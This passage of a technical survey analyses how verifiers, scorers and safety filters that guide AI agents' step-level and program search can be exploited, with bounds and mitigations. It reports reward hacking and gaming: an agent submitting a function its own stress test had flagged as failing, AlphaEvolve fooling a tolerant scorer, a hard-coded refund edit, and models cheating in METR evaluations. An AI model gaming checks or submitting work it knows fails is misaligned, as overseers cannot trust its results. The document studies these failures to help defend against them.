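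For harder web research, the evidence so far is about choosing among whole runs. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are very hard to find but fairly easy to check. One question describes a 1992 video game through facts about its sequels. Finding the game can take a long time, but a few searches are enough to check a suggested title. On average, GLM-4.5 needed 75 tool calls to find an answer and 18 to check one.

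Zeng and colleagues had a second agent check the answers from several complete runs. On 100 questions, this raised GLM-4.5's accuracy from 35.7% to 45% with about 100 additional tool calls. Without a verifier, generating more runs and taking the most common answer needed about 560 additional calls to reach 40.8%. They mention checks at every step only as an idea for future work, so their results are not evidence for or against step-level selection.

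Step-level verification might be harder in this field because a search query in the middle of a run, unlike a proposed answer, has no list of conditions to meet. The verifier has to predict whether the query will help find the answer. Checking is then no easier than searching, so step-level selection may lose the advantage that makes whole-run selection work so well.

Zeng and colleagues also made agents continue searching after they had given an answer, with no verifier choosing among actions. This first raised GLM-4.5's accuracy from 19% to 27%, but pushing agents to continue for too long eventually made results worse. Performance can therefore decline in long runs for other reasons, so a decline does not by itself show that verifier errors have accumulated.

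### Checks that rely on the agent's own results

Sun and colleagues also tried their verifier on agents that were still working. The agent submits claims about its work, and verifier agents check them in the background and send back a counterexample if a claim turns out to be false. With this help, the agent completed 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63. It also solved 11 of 12 research-level maths problems, up from 8, and 45 of 50 tasks that involve finding software vulnerabilities, up from 37.

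Each agent attempted each task once. On Terminal-Bench, 16 tasks were solved only with the verifier and 6 only without it, a split that would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The verifier also made runs take roughly ten times as long, and the unaided agent wasn't given extra computation to match. The experiment tests feedback rather than selection, because no step involved choosing among several candidate actions. It is still good evidence that a verifier can help an agent by influencing it throughout a run.

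On finished runs, the verifier twice marked a failed attempt as successful because it had compared the agent's result with something the agent itself had produced. In one case, the agent had to recover a damaged database, and the verifier checked the recovered contents against the agent's own repaired version.

In another test, the agent had to rank documents by similarity to a query and report the fifth, but it ranked them incorrectly. The verifier checked the answer against the agent's own ranking, found that the reported document was fifth, and gave the run almost the highest possible score. When Sun and colleagues replaced the model behind the verifier with a stronger one, the verifier no longer made this mistake, but it still accepted the faulty database.

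In both cases, an early error became the standard for a later check, much as a loosened test in the web shop would make later edits look correct. The cases show that a verifier may fail this way even when it can open files and run programs, because the files it opens are the ones the agent has changed. The researchers picked the cases from errors they had already found, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

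### Programs that build on the last winner

Some agents don't choose among actions at all but among complete programs. They start with a program that works, run it to measure its score, and ask a language model for an improved version:

```
champion ← a first working program
repeat
    program ← the generator's changed version of champion
    score   ← run program and measure the result
    if score is higher than the champion's score
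        champion ← program
until the budget is used up
```

More elaborate versions keep several good programs and combine them. This design avoids two weaknesses of the web shop agent. It scores each program on measured results rather than a forecast, and it saves older programs so the search can always return to them. But every new program is derived from one that scored well, and if that program exploits the scorer, its descendants probably will too.

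An executable score is also only as reliable as its tests. Sun and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to write a function that finds a small matrix's dominant eigenvalue and the corresponding eigenvector faster than a standard library does. The agent's function used a shortcut formula for two-by-two matrices. The formula is mathematically correct but fails on a computer when the entries differ enormously in size, because the small ones are lost to rounding. The verifier tested 4,083 arrays and found one where the answer was clearly wrong.

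The benchmark had given the program full marks. Its correctness tests used only one random matrix of each size, and its speed test didn't check the answers. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, although it may have been just a bug. The agent's own stress test had reported a failure of this type, but the agent submitted the function anyway. A search that rewards speed would favor a program with such a shortcut as a starting point for later programs.

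Mathematicians have repeatedly seen a search find weaknesses like this. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes applying Google DeepMind's program search AlphaEvolve to dozens of mathematical problems. Terence Tao, a coauthor, recalls a problem about arranging points so that each has several others at exactly the same distance. The scorer accepted distances as equal if they differed only by a tiny numerical error. AlphaEvolve placed many of the points in almost the same spot, so the scorer treated their distances as equal even though the problem wasn't solved.

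If an exploit outscores every honest program, the loop above never replaces it with an honest one, so the recovery rate in the two-state model is zero. If one in a thousand new programs is an exploit, a search of 2,000 attempts ends on an exploit 86% of the time. Keeping old programs on file doesn't help, because nothing in the loop triggers a return to them.

Random error causes a milder problem. Suppose 16 programs are equally good, and the scorer measures each once with an error of one point. The winner's recorded score is about 1.8 points too high on average. A new program that is truly one point better beats this recorded score only 25% of the time. If the search measured the winner again on fresh data before each comparison, the new program would score higher 76% of the time. A lucky score can therefore cause the search to reject better programs long after the selection that produced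 it.

Agents that compete in machine-learning contests train models, estimate their quality on validation data, and submit the program with the best estimate. The contest ranks submissions on test data that the agents never see, so errors in the estimates can lead an agent to submit a worse program than the best one it found. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) compared several such searches. Choosing each final program by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of attempts that won medals by roughly ten percentage points.

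Errors in the validation score explain only part of that difference. A program picked for its test score also benefits from luck on the test data, so even a very good validation score would leave a gap. The result still means that these searches often produced a better program than the one they submitted.

### What a success rate leaves out

Most of the step-level experiments with language models used at most 9 candidates. The results are mainly reported as the share of tasks completed, which combines the benefit of good selections with the harm from bad ones. On Terminal-Bench, the success rate with 9 candidates per step was 54.3%. This result is consistent with selection adding 4.5 points and doing no harm. It is also consistent with selection that would have raised success to about 60%, except that one in ten of the runs that would have succeeded failed because of an exploit.

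The success rates do suggest limits on how common and damaging exploits were. Suppose that 0.1% of candidates are exploits, that the verifier always prefers them, and that a single one ruins the run. Over 40 steps, 4% of runs would contain an exploit without selection, and 30% with 9 candidates per step. For the overall success rate to still reach 54.3%, selection would have to raise the success rate of runs without exploits from 52% to 78%. A verifier that misjudges more than a fifth of all pairs is unlikely to achieve that, so exploits in these tests were probably rarer than 0.1% of candidates or did less damage than assumed here.

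Such reasoning can't show whether errors become more frequent later in a run, because many small misjudgments or one serious early mistake can each lead to a failed task. Failures can also have causes other than selection. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR published time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol that depend on how one scores runs in which the model cheated. This suggests that models can exploit a scorer during long runs, but not that step-level search is the cause.

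To separate these cases, researchers would have to record both the proxy score and the true value at every step, which few studies of language-model agents do. Zainullina and colleagues plotted the verifier's average score over the course of successful and failed runs, but they had no measure of true value. In written mathematics, Yu and colleagues could estimate whether a partial solution was still valid by having the generator finish it several times. With an agent, each continuation may take dozens of steps and needs its own copy of the environment.

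The effects are also small. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, the gain was about 0.2 percentage points per step. A researcher could measure this gain directly by letting the generator finish the task once from the chosen action and once from a randomly picked candidate, then comparing the results. If about half of all attempts succeed, it would take about 500,000 such pairs to clearly distinguish an average difference of 0.2 points from chance.

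A serious decline late in the run would be much easier to detect. If the actions chosen after step 30 were on average 5 percentage points worse than random ones, about 800 pairs would be enough. An experiment of this size looks feasible now that sandboxes can quickly restore earlier states.

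## Ways to limit exploitation of the verifier

A designer can make each selection less extreme, make fewer selections, or stop a wrong action from affecting the rest of the run. Researchers have measured the effects of the first approach most thoroughly, though mainly on single answers and simulated robots.

### Softer selection

Instead of always taking the top candidate, soft best-of-n draws one at random and makes high scores more likely:

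```
chance of choosing candidate i  =  e^(λ·score[i]) / sum over all n candidates of e^(λ·score)
```

With λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and with a very large λ the rule is ordinary best-of-n. At step 12 of the web shop run, best-of-n would never choose the correct edit, which scored 0.81, because the hard-coded refund scored 0.86. With λ = 20, the agent would be 2.7 times as likely to choose the refund as the correct edit.

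Khattar and colleagues tried this on their simulated robot arm with 75 candidates per selection. The table compares best-of-75 with a moderately soft setting for each verifier error. Without selection, the arm completed 43.8% of runs safely and committed a violation in 10.3%.

| Verifier error | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
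| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

With 600 runs per setting, chance alone could produce a difference of four points, and the soft settings in the table are the better ones out of four. But safe completion and violations improved under all three errors, so the benefit is probably real, if modest. It was smallest for noisy positions, where the scores contained little information and a softer rule couldn't recover what was missing.

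The difficulty is choosing λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune, which needs a sample of candidates with both proxy scores and true values. It ranks them by proxy score and looks for the point at which stronger selection stops raising true value. With Q(u) as the average true value at rank u, the conditions are

```
best-of-n:        ∫ Q(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · u^(n−1) du  =  0      (u from 0 to 1)
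soft best-of-n:   covariance of rank and true value among chosen candidates  =  0
```

The first condition sets the derivative of the best-of-n curve V(n) to zero. Under the second, a designer should increase λ as long as the higher-ranked candidates among those the rule tends to choose are still better. Both conditions assume that true value has a single peak. This assumption can fail if the verifier has several separate weaknesses.

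Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 responses to one prompt, after reversing the relation between score and true value in the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, soft selection using the best λ achieved about 10% more true value than best-of-n.

They also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of candidates, with Poisson mean μ, and keeps the one with the highest score. When scores are replaced by ranks, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. A designer has to tune only μ, rather than both n and λ as in soft best-of-n. Tuning μ still requires true values, and a step-level agent may have to finish the task from a candidate to get each one.

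### A bound on what selection can lose

Bakshi and Bose derive a limit on the harm from one selection that holds whatever shape the verifier's errors have. Give each of the N candidates a weight w, equal to N times its chance of being chosen, so that the weights average 1. Without selection every weight is 1. Under best-of-16 the winner has weight 16 and the others have weight 0. The distance moved, s, is the standard deviation of the weights, which is also the square root of a quantity called the chi-squared divergence. If error means score minus true value, then

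```
apparent gain               =  average of (w − 1) · score
true gain                   =  average of (w − 1) · true value
apparent gain − true gain   =  average of (w − 1) · error
                            =  average of (w − 1) · (error − average error)
                            ≤  s · σ
```

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors across the candidates. The fourth line follows because w − 1 averages zero, so an error that all candidates share makes no difference. The last line is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average product of two quantities with mean zero can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. The two sides are equal when the verifier overrates every candidate in proportion to its extra weight.

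The guaranteed gain is therefore the apparent gain minus s·σ. The table applies this to the bell-curve version of the web shop, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 0.08. The agent picks at random from the k highest-scoring of 16 edits, so s = √(16/k − 1).

| Pick from | Distance moved | Apparent gain | True gain if errors are independent | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
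| Best edit only | 3.87 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Best 4 | 1.73 | 0.14 | 0.07 | −0.003 |
| Best 8 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.04 | +0.006 |
| All 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the verifier's errors are independent of true value, an agent that gets this guarantee by picking at random from the best eight of 16 candidates loses more than half of the benefit of picking the top one. The guarantee is worth that loss only if the errors may be concentrated on the candidates that selection favours, as with exploits.

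The bound also shows when to stop. Among all rules that move a given distance, the largest apparent gain comes from the weights

```
w  =  max( 0, (score − c) / λ )
```

where c makes the weights average 1 and λ is now a temperature, so that a lower λ means a harder search. These weights maximize the apparent gain minus λ·s²/2, so at the maximum, moving slightly further adds λ·s to the apparent gain per unit of distance. The possible loss grows by σ per unit. The guaranteed gain is therefore largest where

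```
λ · s  =  σ
```

At the start of the search, each unit of distance raises the apparent gain by one standard deviation of the scores. If σ is at least as large as that standard deviation, no amount of search has a guaranteed gain, and the agent shouldn't select at all. If the agent always takes the top of N candidates, its possible loss grows with √(N − 1). The top score rises much more slowly when scores follow a bell curve, so the guarantee gets worse with every extra candidate.

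In the robot experiments, these chi-squared weights and the usual exponential weights led to similar true returns when they moved the plan equally far. How hard the planner searched mattered more than the formula for the weights.

### Measuring the error on the agent's own candidates

To use the stopping rule, a team needs an estimate of σ. It could train several verifiers and measure how much they disagree, but Bakshi and Bose found that this underestimated the error by a factor of up to 2.8, because verifiers trained on the same labels share mistakes. They instead rank 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans by true return and count the share c that the verifier orders correctly. If scores and returns follow a joint normal distribution, then

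```
ρ  =  sin( π · (c − 1/2) )
σ  =  (standard deviation of the scores) · √(1 − ρ²)
```

If a verifier orders 75% of the pairs correctly, its correlation ρ is 0.71 and the rule allows some search. The rule allows no search if the verifier orders 50% or less of the pairs correctly.

The two researchers repeated the calibration with five separate sets of 100 pairs per task. Using the rule with verifiers trained on 500 synthetic labels, the arm opened the drawer and slid the plate in all 50 runs of each task and kept 94% and 86% of the cloned policy's return. Hard search with the same verifiers succeeded in 8 and 6 of 10 runs. The cloned policy earned more without any search, so on these two tasks the rule only limited the harm from searching. On the Hopper, the rule raised the return from the cloned policy's 502 to 539. On the window task, where search helps, the cautious rule lost some of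 the gain.

These rankings came from the simulator, which has access to the true return. A real robot would need a person to rank the pairs, and that person may make the same mistakes as the verifier. When one researcher ranked 100 pairs to check a verifier trained on that researcher's own labels, the rule relied on the verifier too much and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened in all 10.

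Ties were another cause, in addition to shared bias. Both people called about 70% of the pairs ties, and the remaining pairs were probably the easy ones, which made the verifier look better than it was. After a correction for ties, the first researcher's rankings also led to 10 successes in 10 runs. Random mistakes by the person generally make the rule more cautious, while mistakes the person shares with the verifier can make the rule overconfident.

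### Why a safety filter lets unsafe candidates through

Many systems discard every candidate that a safety model rejects, then choose the highest-scoring one that remains. If the safety model misses an unsafe candidate, that candidate can still be chosen, and it may score very well because it takes a shortcut.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) separates the two parts of this failure. The filter's mistakes determine how many unsafe candidates remain, and the scoring determines how often one of them is selected. In the paper's toy example, 39% of candidates are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The scores of the unsafe 1% have much larger errors. The share of accepted outputs that are unsafe is 2.3% with one candidate and 99.96% with 8,192. Under the same assumptions,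 it is only about 3% with 16 candidates, so the filter's weakness would be hard to notice at that number.

In their experiment with real models, a language model wrote 256 responses to each of 714 harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, filtered them. As the number of candidates grew from 1 to 256, the share of chosen responses that a second classifier labeled unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4% with one reward model but fell to 6.8% with another. The responses and the filter were identical, so the difference came from how the reward models ranked the responses.

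Softer selection limits how far scoring can favour the unsafe candidates, by the same inequality as before:

```
increase in unsafe choices  ≤  s · √( κ · (1 − κ) )
```

Here κ is the share of unsafe candidates among those that pass the filter. The limit doesn't depend on the number of candidates, but it is loose. Softer selection also isn't always safer. With the better reward model, a chi-squared rule chose unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for simply choosing the highest-scoring response, because it relied less on a ranking that happened to favour safe responses.

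For the robot arm, putting the filter first would not have prevented any of the exploits. If the weighted score selects a candidate with no predicted violation, that candidate already has the most predicted progress of all those that look safe, so filtering first and then maximizing predicted progress would select the same one. A filter can remove exploits only if it detects something that the verifier misses.

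Wachi and colleagues assume that the system generates candidates independently, then filters and ranks them once, so their theory doesn't cover step-level search. They suspect that repeatedly steering towards high scores could make the problem worse, but they don't test this.

### Fewer selections

The simplest way to reduce accumulation is to select less often. If one in a thousand candidates is an exploit, using best-of-16 at five steps instead of all 50 reduces the share of runs that contain an exploit from 55% to 12%. The bound on selection pressure falls from 92 nats to 9.

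The benefit remains only if the agent selects at the steps that matter. To find these steps in robot runs, Park and colleagues sample several actions, compare the robot model's internal representations of them, and treat a wide spread as a sign that the choice is important. Giving those steps more weight in the verifier's training raised the success rate on 18 short simulated tasks from 50.6% to 54.7% with one robot model and from 34.9% to 38.1% with another.

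Their robot still selects at every step, so the results only indirectly support skipping the other steps. A coding agent that selects whenever its candidates differ widely would also have a weakness, because a strange exploit among fifteen similar edits increases the spread and could itself trigger a selection.

### Voting on each step

Agents can also correct errors at every step without scoring anything. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. For each move, their system asks a language model for the next move again and again until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, then

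```
chance that the vote is right  =  1 / ( 1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k )
```

If 99% of answers are right (p = 0.99), the system would almost certainly make an error without voting. Requiring a lead of three votes gives it a 34% chance of completing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of four raises that to 99%. If a tenth of the answers were wrong, it would need a lead of eight votes for a chance of about 98%. The system did complete the puzzle without an error, using relatively small models that don't reason before answering.

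Voting is less vulnerable to rare verifier errors than choosing the candidate with the highest score. An exploit that makes up 0.1% of candidates wins under best-of-16 whenever it appears, but to win a vote it would have to appear more often than the right answer. Each model call also includes only the information needed for one move, so the model can't imitate mistakes in a long history.

The formula works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one at any step. If the model prefers the same wrong move 60% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes makes that move win 84% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues discard answers with warning signs, such as a broken format, partly because these answers tend to contain the same mistakes.

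Voting is also harder in the web shop than in the puzzle, because a model can write a correct edit in many ways and identical answers are rare. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge which answers are equivalent, but that would reintroduce a verifier that makes errors. Their system also follows a known strategy, whereas a coding agent has to decide what the next step should be.

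### Judges with the same blind spots

A team might let several judges vote on each candidate instead. This helps much less if the judges make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. For n judges with correlation ρ, the usual formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

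```
n / ( 1 + (n − 1)·ρ )  =  10 / ( 1 + 9 · 0.21 )  =  3.5
```

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

The average correlation between judges doesn't show how often a wrong answer fools most of them, and these cases matter most for exploits. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight judges on answers to 500 competition maths problems. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six judges. A majority vote amplifies whichever verdict most judges tend to give. If an answer fools each judge with a probability of 75%, a majority of nine accepts it 95% of the time.

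More judges therefore help only under a certain condition. Let T be the chance that a right answer passes and F the chance that a wrong one does, with the subscript for the number of judge calls. With many candidates, taking a majority of k calls makes an accepted answer less likely to be right if

```
F_k / F_1  >  T_k / T_1
```

On the maths problems, calling the judge nine times instead of once led it to accept wrong answers 5.2% more often and right answers only 2.6% more often, and the final success rate hardly changed. On GPQA's science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 candidates, raised success by 4.8 percentage points. Iyengar recommends using a small labelled sample to decide how many candidates and judge calls to use, since no fixed rule worked well everywhere.

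### Checkpoints and a second check

A checkpoint shortens the time a wrong action stays in place, but something other than the original verifier has to trigger the rollback. Suppose the web shop agent saves its state every ten steps, and a separate check, perhaps a set of tests the agent can't edit, examines the last ten steps. If those steps fail the check, the agent restores the saved state and redoes them. Without checkpoints or recovery, the run ends in the exploited state 55% of the time.

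If the check catches 80% of exploits and never raises a false alarm, the figure falls to 16%, and the agent takes about 13% more steps. If it catches only 20% because it shares most of the verifier's blind spots, the figure is still 48%. Exploits that the check misses will keep passing, no matter how often the agent repeats the steps.

The harness should restore the agent's record along with the files, because the generator and the verifier both read the record. A short note about what failed could keep the agent from repeating the attempt. If the agent can't undo an action, such as sending a refund, the check has to come before the action.

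A team can also apply the second check once, to the finished run. A check that catches 80% of exploited runs reduces their share of accepted runs from 55% to 20%, but the team has to discard 44% of all runs. Checkpoints achieve slightly more with much less repeated work. However, the agent has not spent 50 steps selecting actions that pass the final check, so that check's usual error rate is more likely to apply.

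Rejecting finished work helps only if there is another attempt to use instead, or if submitting no fix is better than submitting a bad one. In Iyengar's data on SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent with a single run per issue solved 32.5% of issues. This fell to 25.1% when a language-model verifier had to approve each patch, because the verifier also rejected some correct ones.

A second check can repeat the first one's errors even if it is built differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 confident errors by a decision model, a cheaper type of automatic grader. Three language-model judges repeated those errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with the roughly 121 expected from the study's baseline. Part of the overlap may come from ambiguous grading instructions or doubtful labels, which would mislead any grader. A check that runs the refund function on real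 past orders would avoid this source of error because it doesn't rely on a grader's reading of an instruction.

### Labels from the situations the agent reaches

New labels can make the verifier more accurate in the situations that its own selections create. Bakshi and Bose trained the drawer verifier on 250 synthetic labels, ran the planner with it, and collected another 250 from those runs. With all 500 labels, hard search reached an average return of 834 instead of 504.

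They also tried a cautious score, the average of five verifiers minus one standard deviation of their disagreement. With the new labels, this reached 975 and opened the drawer in all 10 runs. That was better than the cloned policy's 898 and about as good as the result with 2,000 labels from ordinary data. With the original 500 labels, it had reached 801. On this task, they found new labels more helpful than any change to the selection rule.

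This method is the verifier's equivalent of the one Ross and colleagues use to avoid quadratic error growth in imitation learning. The evidence for it comes from one simulated task and a single round of new labels. An agent that selects with the improved verifier may reach new situations, so a team would probably have to repeat the process. The labels also have to come from a source that recognises the exploit, because a person who likes the tidy hard-coded refund would confirm the verifier's mistake.

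### Turner's objection to searching for high grades

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that designers shouldn't build agents that aim to find whatever plan a grader rates highest. His essay *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about getting a high rating from a model of their mother. The second child has a reason to look for anything the model rates highly, including behaviour that merely fools it.

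Turner doesn't consider a better grader a real solution, because a capable agent that aims for high grades will look for the weaknesses that remain. He prefers agents that value the outcome itself. Such an agent still evaluates its plans, but it has no reason to choose one that tricks its own evaluation, because the trick wouldn't bring about the outcome.

Selecting for high scores at every step made Zainullina and colleagues' coding agent and Park and colleagues' physical robot clearly more successful. An objection that ruled out all such search would be hard to reconcile with these results.

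But the systems behind these gains only partly fit Turner's description. The generator in the web shop writes edits to fix the bug, not to score well with the verifier, and the search for a high score considers only 16 of these edits. Turner's argument applies more strongly to a search that shapes the candidates.

Bakshi and Bose tested a planner of this type, which repeatedly samples new plans close to the best-scored ones. With a perfect verifier, it was the strongest planner they tried. With learned verifiers, it opened the drawer in 2 of 10 runs and never slid the plate, where ordinary hard search had succeeded in 15 of 20. The gains from choosing among a few proposals that weren't optimized against the verifier are therefore weak evidence that a stronger search against the same verifier would be safe.
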